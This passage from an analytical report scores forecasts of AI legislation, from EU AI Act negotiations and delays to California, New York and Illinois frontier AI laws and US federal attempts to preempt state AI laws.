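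Anyone with access to the negotiations could have known most of these numbers early. The restricted September 2023 table already contained the €15 million and 3% figures, and the €7.5 million and 1.5% figures, more than ten weeks before the all-night sessions.

### Scoring the four disputes

| Dispute | Commission | Council | Parliament | Plain average | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
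| Live facial recognition | 10 | 0 | 100 | 37 | 25 | 12 |
| General-purpose models | 0 | 30 | 100 | 43 | 60 | 17 |
| High-risk definition | 0 | 40 | 100 | 47 | 60 | 13 |
| Fines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 | 58 | 25 |

The plain average has a mean absolute error of 17 points, close to its 20-point error on the EU's economic reforms. Other simple forecasts compare as follows.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error |
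|---|---|
| Average of the Council and the Parliament | 12 |
| Midway between the extremes | 13 |
| Plain average of all three institutions | 17 |
| The Council gets its way | 33 |
| The Commission's text survives | 48 |
| The Parliament gets its way | 49 |

Leaving out the Commission helps because it has no vote on the final text. With only four disputes, the gap between the top three forecasts is too small to mean much. The placement of the results matters more. If the three judged results each moved 15 points towards the plain average, the average's error would fall to 8, and if they moved 15 points away, it would rise to 28. Even then, the plain average would beat the forecasts in which one institution wins everything.

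### The calls for a pause

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans applied from 2 February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, a year later.

In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause to the AI Act. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the duties on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause, and the duties on general-purpose models started in August. In September Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, urged the EU to pause the high-risk rules. His 2024 report had blamed regulation for some of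 Europe's economic weakness.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties. Its Digital Omnibus on AI would have tied them to the arrival of technical standards, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028 in case the standards were not ready. The Council and the Parliament dropped the link to standards and kept the dates. The Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

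| Duty | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| National test programmes ("sandboxes") | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
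| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |

The omnibus also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

For the companies' two requests, a forecast that split the difference was no more accurate than a forecast of no change. The companies asked for a 24-month delay to both the high-risk duties and the model duties. They got 16 months for the high-risk duties and no delay for the model duties. Splitting the difference would have meant forecasting 12 months for each, which is off by 4 months for the high-risk duties and 12 for the model duties. A forecast of no delay is off by 16 months for the high-risk duties and correct for the model duties, so the average error is 8 months either way.

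### What people expected

Most of the published forecasts came from lawyers and officials, who gave dates without probabilities, so Brier scores can't be calculated for them. Some of the dates were right. In June 2023, National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023) forecast a final version before the end of the year. Negotiators reached a deal in December, though the official text was not published until 12 July 2024. Also in June 2023, Peters (2023), writing for the law firm Mayer Brown, expected the Act to apply in 2025 at the earliest, and the first bans did take effect that year. But anyone who took 2025 as the date for the whole Act would have been wrong by more than three years, since the last high-risk duties now start in August 2028.

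The Commission said in July 2025 that there would be no pause, but it proposed a delay four and a half months later. In spring 2026, compliance websites had to advise companies while a delay looked likely but was not yet law. Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026) told companies in May to keep preparing for 2 August 2026. This was sound legal advice, but it would have been a poor forecast of when the rules would apply.

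A base rate could also have misled forecasters. EU laws agreed at first reading take 17 months on average, which would have put the delay in April 2027, long after the duties had started. Laws that only move a deadline pass faster. In 2025 the EU postponed its corporate sustainability reporting rules less than two months after the Commission proposed the postponement. The AI omnibus, which contained more than new dates, took eight months.

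### A late victory for industry, or a law nobody was ready to apply?

There is strong evidence that governments were not ready. Companies that follow official European standards can presume that they comply with the high-risk duties, but those standards did not exist. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to produce them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing that its staff have since updated. The briefing also mentions the difficulty of setting up national supervision. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also explains the delay by the need for companies to have the standards and guidelines before the duties begin.

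The content of the omnibus also suggests that the lobby did not win a clear victory. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, stresses that the Act keeps its risk-based approach and that the main changes concern deadlines and supervisors' powers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a bigger enforcement role for the AI Office, which would be an odd result for a successful lobbying campaign. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, dismisses the changes as "more cosmetic than real".

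There is also evidence that industry influenced the delay. The Commission ruled out a pause in July 2025, after the first standards deadline had already passed, so missing standards alone did not change its mind. Between July and November, the second deadline was missed too, but Draghi also intervened and companies kept up their pressure. The Commission presented the omnibus as part of a wider effort to make Europe more competitive. Companies also won some substantive changes. The omnibus removes overlapping rules for machinery, and Haynes, in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, notes simpler obligations for smaller organisations. The 16-month delay is itself worth money to companies, and it gives opponents more time to seek further cuts.

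The duties on general-purpose models help separate the two explanations, unreadiness and lobbying. These duties also lacked standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. They started on time because the Commission pointed developers to a code of practice instead. It could have tried something similar for high-risk systems, so the lack of standards did not make a long delay unavoidable. But companies had asked for the same pause on the model duties, which they had fought hardest in 2023, and they did not get it. Industry won time only where the authorities were unprepared. Unreadiness best explains which duties were delayed, and lobbying probably helps explain why the EU chose a long postponement over stopgap guidance.

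The new dates could also slip. The EU has postponed its rules on medical devices and its law against imports linked to deforestation twice each. Those examples come to mind because they were delayed, so they overstate the risk. But the standards bodies have published only one standard and have about a year left. The chance that the EU postpones the main high-risk duties again before 2 December 2027 is perhaps one in three.

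## California's frontier AI bills and the state laws that followed

In February 2024, days after EU governments endorsed the AI Act, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California. The bill covered "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems of the time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Within two years California, New York and Illinois had each enacted a frontier AI law that reused parts of SB 1047, so a forecast of no change would have been right for 2024 but wrong for 2026.

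### How the bill changed

Early versions of SB 1047 relied on developers' assurances that their models were not dangerous, which Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* calls a "positive safety determination". Under the March version, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer had to decide before training a model whether it could reasonably rule out certain abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties or carrying out cyberattacks that do $500 million of damage. A developer that could rule them out had to certify this under penalty of perjury, while any other had to adopt safeguards, including the ability to shut the model down. A later draft called the certification route a "limited duty exemption", which *Thoughts on SB 1047*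 explains as paperwork sent to a new state office.

Legislators amended the bill at least nine times. The version that reached the governor (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) differed from the March version in several ways.

| | March 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with over 10²⁶ operations, or similar in performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing, plus costly adaptations of such models |
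| Main duty | Rule out danger under penalty of perjury, or adopt safeguards | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm |
| Overseer | Frontier Model Division | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models |
| Outside audits | Not required | Every year from 2026 |
| Maximum first fine | 10% of development cost, excluding labour | 10% of computing cost |
| Cloud and model prices | Sellers must publish them | No rule |

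Most of the changes favored the bill's opponents, so Wiener had given up much of his opening position before the governor decided. The audit requirement, however, became stricter, since the March version had required audits only "as appropriate". The bill also kept its requirements throughout that developers be able to shut a model down and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

### Supporters, opponents and votes

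The committee's April 2024 analysis lists 41 organisations in favour, including the three sponsors, and nine against. The supporters were mostly AI safety groups and small companies, with a few others such as a district council of the ironworkers' union. The nine opponents were business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, that represented much larger companies. The opponents prevailed, so a forecast based on the number of organisations on each side would have been wrong.

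Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers by treating their models more favourably than newcomers'. A coalition of associations objected that California would add to a patchwork of rules while federal agencies were already writing guidance. Wiener replied that the duties applied only to a handful of companies and copied practices that the leading developers already followed.

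OpenAI, Meta and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, opposed SB 1047. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reports the industry's claim that the testing rules would discourage companies from sharing code. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Anthropic, an AI developer that had asked for changes, concluded that the amended bill was good on balance.

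The Senate first passed the bill 32–1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it 30–9 the next day, according to the article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Senate votes against the bill rose from one to nine even as amendments weakened it.

In a poll whose questions a critic of the bill had helped write, 62% of respondents supported it and 25% opposed it. But few voters were paying attention, so a veto carried little political risk.

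### What forecasters expected

Once the bill had passed, only the governor's decision mattered. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his August blog post *AI #78* that California's legislature never overrides a veto.

Base rates would have led a forecaster to expect Newsom to sign SB 1047, which he vetoed. He vetoed about 15% of the bills that reached him, which implies an 85% chance of a signature. CalMatters (2024) cites an estimate that the state's budget problems accounted for 41% of his vetoes the previous year. On that estimate, he vetoed only about 9% of bills for other reasons, and his message on SB 1047 did not mention its cost. Looking only at AI bills would not have improved the forecast, because he signed 18 of them that September (MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* (2024)).

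People who followed the bill closely were less hopeful. In a forum thread titled *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto SB1047?*, the questioner asked why the estimate was so much higher than the 15% veto rate. Respondents pointed to Newsom's national ambitions, Pelosi's unusual intervention in a state matter and the seven Democrats who had voted no. One put the chance of a veto at 80% and another at 60%.

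On 17 September Newsom said on stage that he worried about the bill's "outsized impact" and its "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers (Fortune (2024)). The chance of enactment on Polymarket fell from 46% to 20% that day, according to Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. Three days later, traders on Manifold's play-money market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* (2024) put the chance of a veto at 77% and the chance of enactment at 23% (17% with his signature and 6% without it).

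| Forecast | Chance that SB 1047 becomes law | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom's usual signing rate | 85% | 0.72 |
| Polymarket before 17 September | 46% | 0.21 |
| Forum respondents | 40% and 20% | 0.16 and 0.04 |
| Manifold, 20 September | 23% | 0.05 |
| Polymarket after 17 September | 20% | 0.04 |

Market forecasts were more accurate than the base rate even before Newsom spoke, because traders had noticed that the bill was unusual. His public remark then accounted for most of the remaining improvement, and anyone could have used it without a market.

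Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, said afterwards that the veto had been obvious since that remark and that the markets had been too slow to reflect it. Mowshowitz asked why, in that case, nobody had profited by betting on a veto. The contract was small, with 519 traders and $554,000 of volume (Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill?*), so it could have stayed mispriced for two weeks. But 20% may also have been about right, because governors do sometimes sign bills they have criticised in public.

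Mowshowitz also used share prices to check whether the bill threatened the AI industry. If it did, shares in companies such as Nvidia should have risen when a veto became more likely, but he saw no significant movement on 17 September or on the first trading day after the veto. This is reasonable evidence against the most dire warnings. It doesn't rule out a modest cost, because the odds moved by only 26 points on 17 September and ordinary daily swings in these shares would hide a small effect.

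### The reason Newsom gave

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he asked three experts, including the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li, to help develop rules he could support.

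Mowshowitz did not believe the first reason, since Newsom had worried two weeks earlier about the bill's effect on small developers. Newsom's next law supports Mowshowitz's doubts. The message, taken literally, implied that Newsom wanted a bill with wider coverage, but the one he signed in 2025 was even narrower. Its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

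Newsom's promise to return to the subject was a better guide to what followed. The state's chamber of commerce thanked him for the veto but expected work on new standards in 2025 (CalChamber (2024)). But a commenter on Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* predicted that the next bill would also be vetoed: "the people with real power will get the veto they wanted".

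### SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the recommendations of the governor's expert group. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators removed a provision for outside audits shortly before the final vote.

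The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had sponsored SB 1047, expected SB 53 to fare better because it dealt only with transparency and Anthropic had endorsed it (*AI Safety Newsletter #63*). Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

At the end of January 2025, Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 51%, which gives a Brier score of 0.24. This question was harder than the one about the veto because nobody yet knew what the bill would contain. A related market put the chance of a New York AI safety bill that year at 25%. If Governor Kathy Hochul's signature in December counts, that forecast scores 0.56.

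### New York's late rewrite

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. The version it passed required safety protocols, annual reviews and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). These maximum fines equal what SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that cost exactly $100 million to train. The act also forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

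New York's governor can get a bill rewritten in exchange for signing it. Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of the state's frontier AI bill with text based on California's law, and at first treated this as her best offer. Legislative leaders refused to weaken the bill that much and won back some of what she had cut, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the original act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, she complained that it imposed "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The amended version became law on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

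The legislature and the governor each won some points outright instead of splitting the difference on every one. The legislature kept its 72-hour deadline, while California allows 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The governor got California's definition of the models covered and a $500 million revenue threshold in place of the test based on training cost. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from the legislature's $10 million to California's $1 million, well below the $5.5 million midpoint, and the maximum for later violations fell to $3 million.

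Predicting only whether Hochul would sign would have left out most of this. For a New York bill, a forecaster needs to consider at least three outcomes: a signature, a signature in exchange for changes, and a veto.

### Illinois brings back the audits

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52–5 in May 2026, and the House followed by 110–0 (anintent (2026)). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds it very similar to the California and New York laws, with the prominent exception that large developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. The revenue threshold is again $500 million (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). Parts of the law take effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't start until January 2028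 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

OpenAI and Anthropic backed Illinois's SB 315, while trade groups criticised it over liability, standards and the effect on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047, which required the same kind of audit. An outside audit costs little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and SB 315 lacks the parts of SB 1047 that could have stopped a release or led to large damages.

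### Which provisions survived

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended (2026) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Liability for damages to the state | Yes | No | No | No | No |
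| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 10%, then 30%, of computing cost | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million for the most serious |

The split-the-difference rule looks very different over two years than over one. On the scale used here, no law scores 0 and SB 1047 scores 100, with the seven provisions weighted equally. A 15-day deadline gets half the credit of a 72-hour one, and a fine one-tenth the size gets one-tenth the credit.

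| Result | Position | Miss for the midpoint (50) | Miss for "nothing changes" (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, September 2024 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| SB 53, September 2025 | 37 | 13 | 37 |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| SB 315, July 2026 | 59 | 9 | 59 |

Across the three enacted laws, the midpoint prediction misses by 14 points on average, and the "nothing changes" prediction misses by 42. The weights are a matter of judgement, and a company might care far more about liability and shutdowns than about publishing a document. Counting the liability and shutdown provisions double lowers the three laws' scores to 29, 23 and 46. The average miss then rises to 17 points for the midpoint and falls to 33 for "nothing changes", so the midpoint is still the closer prediction.

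The comparison also makes the midpoint look more accurate than it is because, like the EU tests, it includes only laws that passed. Most states have no frontier AI law, so a forecast of "nothing changes" has been exactly right there.

The midpoint also predicts only the size of the result, not its content. The laws mostly kept or dropped whole provisions, and even the fines ended up at about a tenth of their original size. Forecasting which provisions would survive required knowing which ones the companies resisted least. Wiener gave a clue in April 2024 when he said that his bill copied the leading developers' own practices. Those developers had largely begun publishing safety frameworks, and every version includes that requirement.

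### What the companies said and spent

Spending is hard to compare because California's lobbying reports, like the federal ones, do not give the amount for each bill. Some money has also gone into elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political fund, Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million. That November the fund chose its first target, Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Hochul signed the act a month later with the promised rewrite. The timing alone does not show that the money influenced her, and she had published her own reasons for the changes.

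The companies' outright opposition in 2024 was a good sign that SB 1047 was in trouble, but it did little to predict the laws that followed. The trade associations' demand for consistency was a better predictor. They wanted a federal standard and did not get one, but New York and Illinois borrowed so heavily from California that Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three states' laws as a national standard in practice.

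The most accurate statement came from Anthropic, which had neither fully backed nor opposed SB 1047. After the veto, its co-founder Jack Clark named two parts of the bill that he considered its core. One, a requirement for developers to produce safety policies for their most powerful systems, became the centre of SB 53 a year later. Illinois enacted the other, "some way of checking they're following their own policies", in 2026.

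## The attempt to override state AI laws by federal law

The trade associations that fought California's bills said they wanted one federal standard. In May 2025 House Republicans proposed a ban on state AI rules with no federal rules to replace them. Republicans then tried to put preemption of state AI laws into the annual defence bill, and in 2026 a bipartisan group attached it to an AI safety bill. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026.

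### Ten years, through the budget

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested a moratorium on state AI laws in a 2024 paper, borrowing from a 1998 law that barred state and local taxes on internet transactions. According to R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, a moratorium clause first appeared on a Sunday night in May 2025, attached to an upgrade of the Commerce Department's computers. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to McDermott's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. The House passed it on 22 May as part of President Trump's tax and spending package.

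An ordinary bill to override state AI laws would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, and industry groups had failed for years to get that many for a federal privacy law. MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* reports that many observers doubted an AI preemption bill could pass, because members would first have to agree on federal AI rules. The budget package avoided both problems. It used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. But under the Byrd rule, senators can strike out anything extraneous to the budget, on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian.

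Most early commentary expected the clause to fail at that point. On 16 May Fortune (2025) gave it "long odds" in the Senate and quoted John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, who did not know whether it would survive the Byrd rule. LawAI, a legal research institute, saw a "clear incompatibility" with the rules and thought at least one senator would probably object. One trader in the Manifold market *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025* argued that passage would in effect require the Senate to end the filibuster.

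These forecasters were right that the clause would fail but wrong about how. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it so that states enforcing AI rules would lose federal broadband money. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, the 5 June text put $500 million in new money at stake. That link made the clause a budget matter, and the parliamentarian approved it. Even then, Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz’s Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025) described its fate as uncertain.

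Cruz's rewrite solved his procedural problem by threatening internet grants that senators wanted for their states, but it also lost him votes. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans thought their own states' AI laws were valuable and objected to putting the popular grants at risk.

### Five years, for about a day

Two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri, were the first senators to oppose the moratorium publicly, according to IAPP. On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz announced a deal to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and exempt laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and people's rights over their name, voice and image.

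The exemptions were weaker than they sounded. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, wrote that night that the text did not seem to protect the laws its drafters meant to exempt. The Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) objected the next day that the text would forbid any state law that "disproportionately burdens" AI systems, and judged the new version worse than the old one.

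Blackburn dropped the deal on 30 June and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 early on 1 July, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. The rest of the package then passed the Senate 51–50 and the House 218–214, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm blog. Trump signed it on 4 July.

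The moratorium was closer to surviving than the 99–1 vote suggests. On the evening of 30 June, a reporter counted three likely Republican votes against it. With the Senate's 47 Democrats and allied independents, that would have made a 50–50 tie, and the amendment to remove the clause would have failed. One more Republican vote was enough to remove it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who favoured a moratorium, said afterwards that Republican leaders had arranged a near-unanimous vote to reunite the party after Blackburn's reversal. Chilson had an interest in making the defeat look narrow, but the reporter's count supports his account. On 29 June, when the clause had the parliamentarian's approval and Blackburn's support, a reasonable forecast would have given it about a 50% chance of surviving.

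Crowd forecasts from that summer do not show that anyone predicted the outcome any better. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) opened on 6 June, and its last crowd forecast was 3%, but that forecast is undated and may have been made after the vote. The 0.1% forecast on Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) was made after the vote.

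### Why money and the White House were not enough

According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it. On the 98 Washington lobbying issues, support from the sitting administration was one of the best predictors of policy change.

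Reconciliation gave a few Republicans unusual power over the moratorium. Leaders needed almost every Republican vote for a package they wanted Trump to sign by 4 July, and they cared far more about the tax cuts than about state AI laws. Dropping the moratorium was the easiest way to keep the package together. The House margin was also thin, and Erie News Now's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had issued a warning over the moratorium.

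Objectors could oppose the override for different reasons. The Markup (2025) lists the dissenting Republicans' reasons as deepfake videos, threats to jobs and the rights of state governments, while Blackburn stressed children and online privacy. Wilson's client politics, in which a few beneficiaries quietly get their way, depends on those who stand to lose being unorganised. Here they included state governments, which already had lawyers, lobbyists and their own senators.

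The moratorium also gave opponents nothing in exchange. When Congress overrode state food-labelling laws in 2016, it created a national label, but the 2025 moratorium came with no federal AI rule. Blackburn argued that Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own protections for children and privacy. Cantwell was also open to federal rules, and said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the result allowed work on a new federal framework.

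### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters tried again in the autumn with the annual defence authorisation act, which often carries unrelated measures but, unlike the budget package, needs 60 Senate votes. LawAI judged that the attempt was unlikely to succeed and that the wider push for a preemption deal would most likely produce nothing. Traders were more optimistic. On 24 November 2025, the price on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027* implied a 38% chance of a preemption law in that Congress, though only six people had traded. In early December, Republicans left preemption out of the defence bill despite Trump's call to include it, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported. By 24 March 2026, the Manifold price had fallen to 24%, with 13 traders.

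On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 instead. A president cannot cancel a state statute by order, so this one worked indirectly, through what State of AI calls "preemption by lawsuit". It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money, the same kind of pressure that senators had just refused to write into law.

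Experts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected most of the order's practical effects to depend on court cases that could take years. One of them, Scott Singer, thought the most likely result was a federal system for reporting AI incidents and that the rest of the order was unlikely to survive in court. The prediction of delay has held up well. On 29 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still listed a first court ruling on the administration's theories as something to watch for.

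The administration came closest to success in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI act, and the state replaced it with the narrower 2026 version before any judge had ruled on whether the original was lawful. A forecast that the administration would win in court would therefore have been wrong, as would a forecast that it would lose. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure on legislators, but they had already postponed the act in 2025, before the task force existed, and local businesses had long wanted it changed.

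The administration has also tried to override state AI laws through a federal agency. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law. An agency's power to do so depends on the authority Congress has given it, as the net neutrality cases showed.

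### Three years, with federal rules attached

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In response, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined two more members of each party in releasing the 269-page draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy AI.

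The draft would also have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois while letting state attorneys general enforce the federal version. One California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking would simply have lost their force.

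The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but noted opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, had already started advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state. Its president, Brad Carson, complained that the bill turned a floor for state laws into a ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but harmful on balance because it overrode too much state law.

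The sponsors narrowed the proposed federal override of state AI laws. On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would stop states from placing new substantive duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. General state laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that deploy AI would stand. A new Commerce Department official would write the detailed rules and license the auditors, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

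*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September. One of the 11 bills that cleared committee would impose the same three kinds of duty as the FRONTIER Act. Committee approval normally raises a bill's chance of becoming law to at most about 27%, but that figure assumes there is still time for a vote.

The price of a related contract had been falling even before the June draft. Kalshi, a regulated US prediction exchange, lists a contract on whether a law restricting products built on large language models will pass by 1 January 2027. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026* shows it at 32% in mid-March, and ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026* at 17% on 3 June. The contract is not about preemption, although a bill combining federal limits with preemption could settle it as "yes".

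| Question | Date of price | Chance given | Brier score if no such law passes in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption law by 3 January 2027 (Manifold) | 24 November 2025 | 38% | 0.14 |
| Preemption law by 3 January 2027 (Manifold) | 24 March 2026 | 24% | 0.06 |
| Law restricting AI products by 1 January 2027 (Kalshi) | mid-March 2026 | 32% | 0.10 |
| Law restricting AI products by 1 January 2027 (Kalshi) | 3 June 2026 | 17% | 0.03 |

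None of these scores would be bad, and part of the improvement over time is simply because less time remained.

### Ten, five, three and the midpoint

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would override | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Almost all AI-specific laws | Passed the House, removed by the Senate |
| 29 June 2025 | Five-year moratorium | The same, with weak exemptions | Collapsed the next day |
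| 4 June 2026 | Three-year preemption | Laws on developing AI models | Sponsors replaced it |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties on developers in three areas | No House vote by mid-September |

In 2025, the split-the-difference rule predicted a five-year moratorium on state AI laws, halfway between none and ten years. Cruz and Blackburn announced a deal for five years, but it lasted about a day, and there was no moratorium. On a scale where no moratorium is 0 and ten years is 100, the rule missed by 50 points, while a forecast of no change was correct.

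The midpoint between the two sides' positions predicted the next offer better than it predicted the law. Halfway between overriding state AI laws for five years and not overriding them at all is two and a half years, and the following year's draft proposed three. Keniston and colleagues found that people also tend to make offers near the midpoint in ordinary haggling, but two steps are very little evidence, and the people making the offers changed between them.

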